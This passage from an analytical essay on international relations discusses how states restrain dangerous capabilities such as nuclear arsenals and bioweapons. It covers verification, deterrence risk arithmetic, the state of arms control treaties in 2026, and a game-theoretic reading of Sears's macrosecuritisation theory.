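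Mutual restraint fits natural pandemics slightly better. Governments could agree to limit activities that help viruses pass from animals to people, such as the trade in live wild animals, and each would benefit from the others' limits because an outbreak in one country can spread to the rest. But viruses would still cross over by other routes, so most protection would have to come from early warning, vaccines and hospitals, which are forms of resilience. Governments might also promise not to hoard vaccines as long as others do not. This promise is conditional, as mutual restraint is, but it falls outside the definition because a stock of vaccine is not a dangerous capability.

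Dangers that small groups can create are harder to prevent through mutual restraint, because a treaty between governments does not bind a cult or a criminal gang. States can still limit what such groups might steal or buy, which is a promising approach to nuclear weapons. Nobody can make one without fissile material, which gives off detectable radiation, and Deudney estimates that the world's supply would roughly fill a high-school basketball gymnasium. If states counted it all, stopped making plutonium for weapons and guarded the existing supply, a small group would have great difficulty getting any. This approach works less well for pathogens, because a tiny sample can reproduce. Once the equipment and knowledge to produce them are widely available, restraint between governments leaves most of the danger in place.

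Bostrom has argued that if technology ever allowed individuals to devastate civilisation, governments might have to watch their own citizens extremely closely to prevent it. Hobson and Corry treat this as the most dramatic example of where an uncritical faith in security can lead. Deudney also warns that measures against terrorism erode individual rights. The problem is especially awkward for a republican theory, because mutual restraint was supposed to protect people from one another without creating a power that dominates them all. States might restrain one another in this way while each became more despotic at home.

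Finally, some technologies have civilian uses that are hard to separate from the dangerous ones. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can, after some changes, enrich it further for bombs. A large rocket can launch a satellite or, with different equipment, a warhead, which complicates any ban on ballistic missiles. States could give up the technology and lose its benefits. They could also permit it under inspection, but then inspectors would have to judge what a plant is for, and its owner could switch to weapons fairly quickly. A limit works better if it can target a step that only the dangerous use requires, such as enrichment far beyond the level that power stations need.

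With fossil fuels, ordinary civilian use is itself the source of the danger, so inspectors have no hidden purpose to discover, and a coal power station is hard to conceal. Restraint is difficult because governments have to limit something their economies depend on.

Mutual restraint suits large nuclear arsenals best, because a few states own most of the weapons, the weapons have little civilian value, and missiles and test explosions are relatively easy to observe. It also suits climate change in principle, since it acts on the cause, but many more countries have to take part and each has much more to give up. State biological weapons programmes involve a limited number of parties but are easy to hide. Restraint between states is a useful supplement to policing against the weapons of small groups, but it does very little against asteroids and most natural pandemics.

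### Cheating and withdrawal

Even where restraint is a suitable response to the danger, a party may secretly break the agreement. Those that keep to it could end up weaker than a rival that has been arming for years. Verification reduces this risk through satellite photographs, data exchanges, instruments that detect explosions, and on-site inspections.

Repeated inspections can make long-term cheating very risky, even though any single inspection may miss it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each yearly visit has a 30 per cent chance of discovering a secret programme. If the visits are independent, the chance that at least one of five discovers it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. A programme that takes only one year faces a single visit, so the chance of discovery is only 30 per cent. Verification is therefore much better at catching programmes that need years and large factories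 than those that need a few months and a laboratory.

Verification does not have to catch every violation to be useful. A few hidden warheads would make little difference to a rival that had hundreds, but could be decisive in a world that had otherwise abolished them. As states move from capping their arsenals towards eliminating them, the danger from those arsenals falls, but states need better verification because smaller violations begin to matter.

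Detection also has to come early enough for the others to respond before a cheat can build a dangerous advantage. If the cheat needs twelve months and the others notice after three, they have nine months to respond. If they can restore the balance in six, the cheat gains little. If they need twelve, it has three months in which to exploit its lead.

Verification cannot ensure that states respond well to a suspected violation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, and Russia denied it. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not settle the dispute. After five years of argument the United States withdrew, which ended the treaty and left both countries free to build the missiles it had banned.

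A state can also leave a treaty without cheating. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences, in June 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. Verification can give early warning that a state is preparing to leave, for example if it reopens a factory, but it cannot make the state stay.

Deudney argues that his nuclear union should explicitly allow states to withdraw. To keep a state in against its will, the others would need a power strong enough to coerce it, and the union would begin to turn into the world state he wants to avoid. States would also be less willing to join a union they could never leave. Mutual restraint without a ruler therefore requires accepting that some states may withdraw.

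Agreements can still make leaving slow. A state that has only taken its warheads off its missiles may be able to put them back within days or weeks. If it has dismantled them and given up most of its fissile material, rearming would take much longer, giving the others time to negotiate or rearm themselves. Deudney compares this to lengthening a fuse. He favours dismantling all deployed nuclear weapons but letting states keep some capacity to rebuild them, at isolated and heavily protected sites that would be alike in every country and open to mutual monitoring. A state that began to rebuild would know that the others could see it and do the same, so this reserve, which he calls a "recessed deterrent", would help protect the agreement.

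## Whether nuclear deterrence is already mutual restraint

Many scholars of international relations think Deudney's plan to dismantle all deployed nuclear weapons would remove what has kept the great powers at peace. Nuclear-armed states have never fought a full-scale war with one another, and these scholars argue that they have held back because each could destroy the other. If that is right, deterrence already produces restraint without a treaty.

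### The case that deterrence restrains

The American realist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make it much harder for leaders to misjudge what a war would bring. Before 1945 a government could attack in the hope of a quick victory, as many leaders on both sides did in 1914. With nuclear weapons, a leader needs no fine calculation to see that a war could destroy the country's cities. Waltz thought that even a modest chance of retaliation would deter an attack, since no province is worth that loss. A state therefore needs only a second-strike force, one that could survive a surprise attack and still hit back, such as missiles on submarines. Once both sides have one, more warheads add very little to deterrence. Waltz concluded in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might even be a good thing.

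Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, put more weight on mutual vulnerability. A country that is losing a nuclear war can still destroy the winner, so neither side can protect its own people unless the other holds back. In a 1989 book on the nuclear revolution, Jervis argued that this gives even bitter enemies a strong common interest and should make them cautious in crises and slow to challenge the status quo. But he complained that American planners kept looking for a nuclear advantage as though one were still possible.

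The Kargil war of 1999 gives some support to both views. A year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir. India fought for about two months to push them back, but kept its aircraft on its own side of the dividing line, which made the fighting harder. It probably did so partly because it feared a nuclear war and partly because it wanted foreign sympathy. But fear of nuclear war had not stopped the incursion, and Pakistan's generals may have dared to try it because they had nuclear weapons.

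The long peace among the great powers is weaker evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war than it looks. According to *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022), wars between great powers have averaged about two a century in the modern era. At a steady rate of 2 per cent a year, there would be about a 20 per cent chance of no such war between 1945 and 2026 even if nuclear weapons had made no difference.

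### A treaty to keep both sides vulnerable

Because deterrence requires each side to remain open to attack, a missile defence can be more provocative than a weapon. Suppose country B has 1,000 warheads, and country A could destroy 900 of them in a surprise attack. The remaining 100 would still deter A. If A then built 100 good interceptors, it might hope to stop most of those. The same interceptors would be almost useless against B's full force, so B would have reason to fear that A meant to strike first. B could respond by building more missiles, or by planning to launch early in a crisis, before A could destroy them.

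The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put this reasoning to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. By McNamara's account, Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and aggression immoral. The Soviet Union accepted the American logic in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two sites with no more than 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union used its site to defend Moscow, and the United States used its site to protect missile silos in North Dakota until closing it in 1976.

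The ABM Treaty was mutual restraint, but it limited defences against missiles, and its purpose was to preserve deterrence by keeping both populations exposed. It could also have helped to limit offensive weapons, because a country needs fewer missiles when its opponent has no missile defences. The two governments did freeze their numbers of missile launchers in a companion agreement. But the freeze allowed them to fit several warheads to each missile, which they did, and their arsenals went on growing.

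Missile defences and limits on missiles remained linked after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after it expired, and asked the United States in return to do the same and not to build up its missile defences, according to *Reuters* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg.

### Limits on use and limits on means

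The mutual restraint that Sears wanted limits the means of destruction. Nuclear deterrence restrains their use but keeps them ready, because an empty threat deters nobody. A defender of deterrence could still claim that it meets the definition of mutual restraint, since launching a nuclear attack is a dangerous activity and each side refrains from it as long as the other does. Read that loosely, though, the definition would also cover two men who hold loaded pistols to each other's heads.

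In practice, restraint in use and limits on means differ in how much time other states have to respond to a failure. If restraint in use breaks down, thousands of warheads can be in flight within the hour. A breach of a limit on means usually leaves more time.

Deterrence also does little to prevent a war that nobody intends. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm. Fear of retaliation could not have prevented the error, since the Americans had done nothing. The alarm was dangerous because both sides kept missiles ready to launch at short notice, which each believed deterrence required.

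Most nuclear arms control has combined deterrence with mutual restraint. New START, for example, limited warheads but left each side with more than enough to destroy the other. Waltz and Jervis were right that deterrence restrains governments, but whether humanity can rely on it depends on how often it fails and how much damage each failure does.

### The arithmetic of a standing risk

If deterrence has the same small chance *p* of failing every year, the chance that it fails at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Take 0.5 per cent a year, purely as an illustration. Over 100 years the chance of failure is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent, and over 500 years it is about 92 per cent. Other starting points give these results:

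| Chance of failure each year | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.25% | 22% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 92% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Rendall thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is nearer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. *Can humanity achieve century nuclear peace* surveyed 110 specialists, whose median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people in a single event by 2045. Spread evenly over about two decades, that is roughly 0.25 per cent a year. Deterrence has not failed since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but this does little to narrow the range. With a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, the chance of reaching 2026 without a failure would have been 68 per cent.

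Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues that analysts know too little to attach a statistical probability to nuclear war. It says they should keep to relative judgements, such as "more likely than yesterday", and state their confidence in them. That is a fair warning about any single row of the table, but it doesn't undermine the general point that any yearly risk that stays above some fixed level, however low, adds up to near certainty if it lasts long enough. Rendall compares deterrence to air travel. Skilled pilots and careful engineers make a crash unlikely on any one flight, but no airline can expect to fly forever without one.

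The calculation may make deterrence look worse than it is, because it counts every failure alike, though a failure could mean one warhead fired at a ship. If only one failure in ten caused civilisation to collapse, a 0.5 per cent annual risk of failure would mean a 0.05 per cent annual risk of collapse, or about 5 per cent over a century. Rendall replies that states are no more likely to keep every nuclear war small for the rest of history than to avoid nuclear war altogether.

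The sum also assumes that the risk never falls. If it started at 0.5 per cent a year and halved every decade, the total chance of deterrence failing would stay below 10 per cent over any period. Deterrence might therefore be tolerable as a temporary arrangement while states reduced the danger by other means. The same calculation applies to a disarmament treaty, which could also collapse in any year, although its collapse need not lead immediately to war.

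### Why each generation accepts the gamble

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears's work, attributes the persistence of deterrence partly to how its benefits and harms are distributed. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major war rarer, and people alive today enjoy that benefit immediately. Much of the expected harm falls on other countries and on people not yet born. Each generation in the nuclear states may therefore consider deterrence a good gamble, including the generation in which it fails. Rendall makes the same argument and calls deterrence a "front-loaded" good, a term the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used for fossil fuels.

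If deterrence has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each year, an adult with 40 years to live has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it fail. Without nuclear weapons, and with great-power wars at their old rate of two a century, the same person would have a 55 per cent chance of living through at least one. If deterrence prevented all of those wars, it would seem the better choice. Another adult facing the same figures 40 years later could reasonably choose it too.

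The bargain looks different if this person counts deaths instead of wars. At these rates conventional war is four times as likely as nuclear war, so deterrence saves lives on average only if a nuclear war would kill fewer than four times as many people. The Second World War killed about 70 million, which puts the break-even point at 280 million. A large nuclear war that ruined harvests could kill billions, so at 0.5 per cent a year deterrence is a bad gamble even for the living. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is only 0.05 per cent, the break-even point rises to 2.8 billion deaths and the living might benefit. The claim that each generation gains from deterrence therefore depends on a low yearly risk.

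Surveys suggest that most people do not reason this way. Rendall cites two from 2018 in which Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetime at close to 50 per cent. In three Russian surveys between 2015 and 2018, at least three-quarters of respondents agreed that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would lead to human extinction. People who believed this and cared only about themselves would surely demand that their governments act. Yet by mid-2022, with Russian troops in Ukraine, Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem by a wide margin.

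An American study from 1986, which both articles use, asked people why they had not chosen nuclear war as the most important problem. Most often, they said nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment, inflation and budget cuts mattered now. Some also felt they could do nothing about it. Both answers sound more like procrastination than a calculated decision to leave the problem to future generations. The high probabilities also need some caution, since people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea.

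The psychology of rare disasters supports the same conclusion. Few people alive remember Hiroshima, and every decade without nuclear war makes existing practice seem safer. People also respond weakly to differences in scale. In one experiment Rendall describes, when one war killed eight times as many people as another, subjects judged it to be only twice as large.

### Whether disarmament would bring back conventional war

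The main argument against giving up nuclear weapons also comes from the comparison with conventional war. If nuclear weapons have prevented a third world war, giving them up could allow one, fought with modern aircraft, drones and missiles. The evidence that they have prevented one is uncertain, as the 20 per cent figure shows, but nobody would want to find out by disarming.

This objection has much less force against deep cuts than against abolition. *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* (Rendall, 2007) argues that minimum deterrence, which relies on a small force able to survive an attack and retaliate, should be as stable as deterrence with thousands of warheads. It adds that realists who expect wars to continue should want deep cuts even if small forces are less stable, presumably because the eventual war would do less damage. Waltz's own reasoning also supports deep cuts,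 since he thought extra warheads added little once a state could retaliate. Donald Trump said much the same to Fox News in November 2026, "You only need about ten," but added that deep cuts were a hard thing for him to do (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

Small arsenals are easier to destroy in a surprise attack because an enemy has fewer targets to hit. If states abolished nuclear weapons completely, two of them might go to war and race to rebuild. The economist Thomas Schelling thought this possibility could make states in a disarmed world very nervous during a crisis. Deudney's recessed deterrent is meant to make such a race pointless, though no one has tried it.

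Keeping the weapons does not rule out a conventional war either. In the Taiwan wargame that Lewis-Jones cites, deterrence had already failed to prevent a war between two nuclear powers, and some rounds escalated to a strategic nuclear exchange. The game's organisers stressed how hard it was to predict where nuclear escalation would end. A side that is losing may have to choose between a bad settlement, defeat and the use of nuclear weapons. Ordinary military operations can also make leaders face that choice sooner. If American aircraft bombed a Chinese command centre that directed both conventional and nuclear forces, Chinese leaders might think they were about to lose their ability to retaliate.

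### Deterrence as part of a state's identity

Lewis-Jones offers a different explanation of why governments keep the gamble going. States need "ontological security", a stable sense of what they are, as well as physical safety, and they can get it from a dangerous routine. After decades of arming against the same rival, a country understands itself and its enemy through that routine, and disarmament would upset that understanding. One of Lewis-Jones's examples is NATO's declaration that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. On this account, evidence that deterrence is dangerous will not be enough to change policy, because the policy also supports the state's sense of what it is.

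Lewis-Jones reaches this conclusion too quickly, by arguing that states that practise deterrence cannot be acting for the sake of survival because deterrence threatens it. A government that fears conquest more than nuclear war can accept deterrence in order to survive, as the realist reply to Sears assumed. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a state is motivated by identity or fear, since either would lead it to keep its arsenal. A better test would be whether a state keeps its weapons after the threat has gone. Britain and France kept theirs after the Soviet Union collapsed, though they made cuts and could say that the threat might return, as it did.

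Still, identity probably has some influence. After meeting Putin and Xi Jinping in November 2026, Trump said that nuclear reductions should happen but were "hard to do psychologically", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. He described the obstacle as psychological rather than calling reductions militarily unwise.

In 1959, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the superpowers' confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. He warned that the superpowers might play safely a few times, but that sooner or later losing face would seem worse than annihilation. In *Reclaiming nuclear politics?*, van Munster and Sylvest (2014) call four thinkers nuclear realists: Russell, John Herz, the American critic of technology Lewis Mumford and the German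 philosopher Günther Anders. The four wrote mainly between 1952 and 1963, as the hydrogen bomb replaced the atomic bomb, and believed that modern society could escape collective suicide only by changing its foundations.

All four rejected the strategists' view of nuclear war as a problem to be managed rationally. Anders wrote that after Auschwitz and Hiroshima, "Mankind as a whole is exterminable", and thought that people could now build things whose effects they could not imagine. Rendall's surveys support this to some extent, since people who said they expected a nuclear war still gave it little thought. The nuclear realists treated humanity as what needed protection some sixty years before Sears did, but their warnings did not persuade the governments that owned the weapons.

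### Nuclear limits at the end of 2026

Those governments now face fewer limits than at any time since 1972. The main agreements stand as follows:

| What the agreement limits | Agreement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed US and Russian strategic weapons | New START (2010) | Expired in February 2026 |
| US and Russian missile defences | ABM Treaty (1972) | Ended in 2002 |
| US and Russian ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km range | INF Treaty (1987) | Ended in 2019 |
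| Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | In force, but China never joined |
| All nuclear explosions | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Never entered into force |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Outer Space Treaty (1967) | In force |
| The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | In force |

New START had been failing for years before it expired on 5 February. Besides capping warheads, it limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and provided for inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and that Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. According to a compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists'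 *The Aftermath*, Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of that year. The numerical limits therefore seem to have roughly held for several years without inspectors.

No new limits have replaced them. Putin offered to keep to the numbers for another year, without verification, and Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). American officials discussed a wider treaty with Russia in Geneva in February and planned a similar meeting with China, but by December no negotiations were under way. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* recounts that Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, had warned the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead by loading extra warheads onto its existing missiles. The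 United States could also add warheads without building new missiles.

The United States wants any new treaty to include China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. China has traditionally answered that the United States and Russia, which have larger arsenals, must make deep cuts first. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That statement is about the use of nuclear weapons, and the three leaders announced no steps to limit their arsenals.

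Before the meeting, Xi called nuclear weapons a sword of Damocles hanging over humanity and said that states should eventually destroy them all. This is the language of humanity securitisation, yet China is rapidly adding warheads. The great powers can evidently agree in public that nuclear war would be a disaster and still put their rivalry first.

The United States and Russia still notify each other before certain missile launches and run centres that exchange urgent messages around the clock, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. On 11 September 2001 the American centre assured Moscow that US forces had gone on alert for defensive reasons. Such measures make a war by mistake less likely, but they do not remove any warheads.

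The same analysis proposes that all three powers voluntarily keep to New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China is unlikely to reach that number even if it loads every launcher it has, so it would give up little for now by agreeing. Without formal verification, however, the arrangement could become unstable.

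## How agreement on a threat can lead to restraint

In a doctoral thesis, Sears examined why states so rarely take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind, and attributed this mostly to relations among the great powers. No world body can act on humanity's behalf, so the success of a warning about a danger to humanity depends on whether the great powers agree on it.

Inside each great power, officials compete for the attention of decision-makers. Some practise humanity securitisation, warning that a new weapon could kill everyone, so all countries must do without it. Others practise national securitisation, warning that a rival may get the weapon first, so their own country must hurry. Sears argued that if humanity securitisation prevails, it "can open space for" a consensus among the great powers. If national securitisation prevails, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the weapon,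 and each government puts its own power first.

Three conditions affect whether a government treats a weapon mainly as a shared danger or as a source of national advantage. The first is whether the distribution of power among states is stable. A government that expects to keep its rank is freer to worry about a shared danger, but if a rival is catching up, a weapon that might restore the old lead looks far more valuable. The second is the interests of domestic groups and their influence over the state. Generals who would operate the weapon, for example, usually see the head of government more often than physicists who want to ban it do. The third is leaders' own beliefs about threats, which may lead two presidents who read the same briefing to fear different things.

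Sears studied three cases closely: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of three conditions by comparison alone, especially since the AI case had no outcome when Sears wrote. Testing the conditions properly requires tracing how leaders reasoned in each case. Researchers can do this fairly well from archives for the 1940s, but hardly at all for decisions still under way.

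### Acceptance and response

Sears argued for mutual restraint in the 2020 article, while the thesis examined when the great powers agree on a threat. Gideon Futerman connected the two ideas in the 2024 essay *Against Aschenbrenner*, arguing that successful macrosecuritisation gives states the basis for mutual restraint. This explicit claim is Futerman's reading of Sears, though a natural one.

The claim that successful macrosecuritisation leads to restraint may be true only by definition. Sears counted a macrosecuritisation as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presented it as an existential threat to humanity and offered a way to survive, but did not get a response from states "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". Success would then mean a sufficient response. If only mutual restraint can remove a danger, every success includes restraint, and saying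 that success leads to restraint is like saying that recovery leads to health. Futerman also relies on the definition, reasoning that national securitisation must be dangerous because it ends in failure, and failure means that the danger remains.

The founders of securitisation theory set a lower standard for success in their 1998 book. There, a securitisation succeeds once the audience accepts the claim firmly enough to make emergency measures legitimate, whether or not anybody adopts them. Success defined this way does not include restraint, so it makes sense to ask whether it makes restraint more likely.

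To find out, a historian would first have to establish whether a government accepted that the threat was real, and then look at what it did about the weapon. Speeches are poor evidence because a government can easily make them without believing them. Cabinet minutes, private letters and spending are better evidence, but the spending has to be on something other than restraint, or the argument becomes circular again. For example, a government that believed an engineered pathogen could kill everyone might pay for vaccine research, or move the issue from the health ministry to the head of government's office.

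Acceptance of a threat and restraint do not always seem to occur together. Trump, Putin and Xi declared at Shenzhen that nobody can win a nuclear war, but they limited nothing. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which is why Belfield, in *Nathan Sears*, questions whether the ban belongs among the successes. Belfield also suggests the limits on anti-ballistic missiles as an excellent example of great-power consensus. They were, but the superpowers agreed only to keep deterrence working, not to put humanity ahead of their rivalry. If anything, the ABM Treaty is evidence that states can restrain themselves without a successful macrosecuritisation.

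Governments can also use the same words about different dangers. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares how the United States, the European Union and China present artificial intelligence as a threat, and finds that their language has converged while their policies have not. It attributes the difference to "institutional logics", the settled ways each administration turns a threat into rules. Chinese officials, for instance, treat threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and respond with comprehensive, state-centred regulation. Three governments that all call a technology an existential threat may therefore have little to negotiate about, because each is worried about a different danger.

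Futerman's claim is defensible if it means that accepting the warning makes restraint more likely but doesn't guarantee it. It then requires an explanation of what changes in a government's calculations when its leaders come to believe the warning.

### A game between two states

Suppose that two rival states can each build a new weapon or refrain. The numbers are invented. A state that builds alone gains 3 in influence and bargaining power, and its rival loses 3. If both build, the gains cancel out. But the weapon may cause a catastrophe in which each state loses an amount *C*. The chance of catastrophe is zero if neither builds, 5 per cent if one does and 6 per cent if both do.

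A state that builds alone can therefore expect 3 − 0.05*C*, and a state that refrains while its rival builds can expect −3 − 0.05*C*. If both build, each can expect −0.06*C*. If both refrain, each gets zero. For three values of *C*, a state's prospects are:

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both refrain | It builds alone | Both build | It refrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1 | −2.4 | −5 |
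| 100 | 0 | −2 | −6 | −8 |
| 400 | 0 | −17 | −24 | −23 |

At *C* = 40, building is better for each state whatever its rival does. It yields 1 instead of 0 if the rival refrains, and −2.4 instead of −5 if the rival builds. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states build and get −2.4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both refrained.

At *C* = 100, a state does better to refrain if its rival refrains (0 against −2) and to build if its rival builds (−6 against −8). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both states prefer mutual restraint, and each will refrain if it is confident enough that the other will.

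At *C* = 400, refraining is better in every case, even against a rival that builds (−23 against −24). Neither state needs a treaty.

The boundaries between these situations are at *C* = 60 and *C* = 300. Building is worth 3 to a state whatever its rival does, because it either wins an advantage of 3 or avoids a loss of 3. The first state to build adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which gives it an expected loss of more than 3 once *C* is above 60. The second adds only one more point, so its expected loss from building exceeds 3 only once *C* is above 300.

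Macrosecuritisation matters in this game because *C* is the cost as leaders see it. If scientists convince both governments that a weapon they had thought of as a bigger bomb could end civilisation, the perceived cost might rise from 40 to 100, even though the weapon has not changed. Each government would then keep an agreement if it trusted the other to keep it, whereas before, an agreement would have been worthless because each would have broken it. Persuading leaders that the catastrophe is more likely would have a similar effect.

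People are likely to underestimate at first how much harm an existential threat could do. Hans Morgenthau complained in 1961 that people still thought of nuclear death as only "a quantitative extension of the mass destruction of the past" (quoted by Lewis-Jones). Rendall argues that psychological biases lead people to give the threat of nuclear war less attention than it deserves.

### How much trust the middle range requires

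Between 60 and 300, a state has to ask how likely its rival is to refrain. Call that probability *q*. Refraining is the better bet if *q* is greater than (300 − *C*) ÷ 4*C*, which gives these thresholds:

| Perceived cost (*C*) | Confidence needed that the rival will refrain |
|---|---|
| 80 | 69% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 150 | 25% |
| 200 | 12.5% |

Acceptance of the threat and verification can therefore partly replace each other. The more leaders fear the threat, the less reliable inspections need to be before they will hold back. Verification determines whether leaders hold back when their fear is strong enough to make agreement attractive but too weak to make any of them refrain alone.

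Promises reassure a rival much less than inspections do. At *C* = 100, a state that has secretly decided to build still wants its rival to refrain, because it will then get −2 instead of −6. It has as much reason to promise restraint as an honest state does, so the rival learns very little from the promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about games of the same type. The same problem helps explain why joint declarations on nuclear war, however sincere, have not led the signatories to cut their arsenals.

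The game also shows why Sears insisted on consensus. If only one government accepts the warning, that may change nothing. Suppose one state puts the cost at 100 and the other at 40. The sceptical state will build whatever the other does. The worried state can work this out and will build too, since −6 is better than −8. To an outsider, the two would look equally reckless, even though one had accepted the warning.

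Fear of a rival can make the advantage at stake look larger. If leaders believe that falling behind would be a disaster, they may value the advantage at 6 instead of 3, which doubles both boundaries, to 120 and 600. A perceived loss of 100, which was enough for conditional restraint, now leaves the states in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, the catastrophe must be more than 20 times as large as the advantage before agreement is possible, and more than 100 times as large before a state will refrain alone.

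Sears's three conditions fit fairly easily into the game. A shifting balance of power makes the advantage look larger. Domestic groups influence which estimates reach the head of government, and a weapons laboratory has a clear interest in high estimates of the advantage and low estimates of the danger. Leaders' beliefs affect how they see the catastrophe and how far they think they can trust the rival.

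All of this assumes that the first programme brings most of the risk. That seems reasonable for an engineered pathogen, which could escape from one laboratory and spread everywhere. If each programme instead added 5 points, both boundaries would be at 60, and there would be no middle range in which a state's choice depended on what it expected of its rival. Carbon dioxide is closer to this pattern, since a tonne from one country warms the planet about as much as a tonne from another.

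If one programme brought a risk of only 1 per cent and two together brought 6 per cent, the middle range would become a game of chicken. Each state would want to build only if the other refrained, so each would try to commit to building first. Nuclear arsenals may partly fit this pattern, because a nuclear war usually needs two sides. Inspections could not settle such a contest, because a state that knew its rival had refrained would find building more attractive.

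### Other conditions for restraint

The game has only one round, but real rivals face each other for decades, which makes restraint easier. At *C* = 40, a state that secretly builds gains 1 until its rival finds out. If the rival then builds too, both expect to lose 2.4 in every later round, so one such round more than cancels the gain. Two governments that care mainly about their own power could therefore keep a treaty as long as each could detect the other's cheating in time to respond. This is probably how the United States and the Soviet Union kept most of their arms control agreements, without ever putting humanity before their rivalry.

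Macrosecuritisation is needed most when there may be no later chance to retaliate, because a short lead would be decisive or the first accident would be fatal. The threat of retaliation then deters little, so restraint has to come from fear of the catastrophe itself.

Inspectors also need something they can check. Rabitz (2025) notes in *A theory of international technology regulation* that when one state's gain is largely another's loss, the parties are tempted to defect, so their agreements need provisions for reporting, monitoring or enforcement. A limit on missile silos is easy to check because satellites can photograph them, but a promise not to use a laboratory for harmful purposes is very hard to check because the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon.

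A low military value makes restraint easier in the same way that a high perceived cost does. If the advantage from building falls from 3 to 0.5, the boundaries fall to 10 and 50, and leaders who put the cost at only 60 will refrain without any assurance. The advantage may be small because the weapon is unreliable, because it might harm the troops who use it, or because states have a substitute. A government with a secure nuclear deterrent loses little by giving up another weapon of mass destruction, just as a manufacturer with a safe refrigerant loses little by giving up a harmful one.

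This makes Sears's theory harder to test. If restraint follows warnings mostly when the thing given up has little value, the warnings may have had less effect than they appear to. Stronger evidence that accepting the threat was real made a difference would be a case in which states gave up something they still thought useful.

The burden must also fall on all the states whose restraint is needed, or those states must find a way to share it. Rabitz argues that countries with advanced capabilities in a technology tend to see its benefits, while countries without them tend to see its harms. States with strong cyberwarfare forces are less keen on international controls than states with weak forces, and governments with large agricultural biotechnology industries want looser safety rules than other governments do. The more unevenly a technology is spread, the less states' preferences overlap.

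Payment can sometimes secure restraint when states disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose the state that could build puts its loss from a catastrophe at 40, and its neighbour puts its own at 400. If the first state builds alone, it expects to gain 1 and its neighbour expects to lose 23. The neighbour could offer anything between 1 and 23 for restraint and leave both better off. Rabitz describes a common form of such payment, in which states trade concessions on unrelated matters, such as market access in return for an arms limit. The drawback is that these payments give other states a reason to start building.

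### Acting before the technology takes hold

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, governments can change how it develops fairly easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become slow and expensive.

Rabitz extends this dilemma to international politics. Early on, nobody is sure what a technology will do or what it will be worth, and only a few countries have it, so governments disagree about whether they need rules. They usually settle for declarations and voluntary guidelines. As the technology spreads and people learn more about it, binding agreements become easier to reach. But by then companies, ministries, laws and habits have grown up around it, which Rabitz calls sociotechnical lock-in. The weak early rules make this worse, because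 later negotiators build on them instead of starting again.

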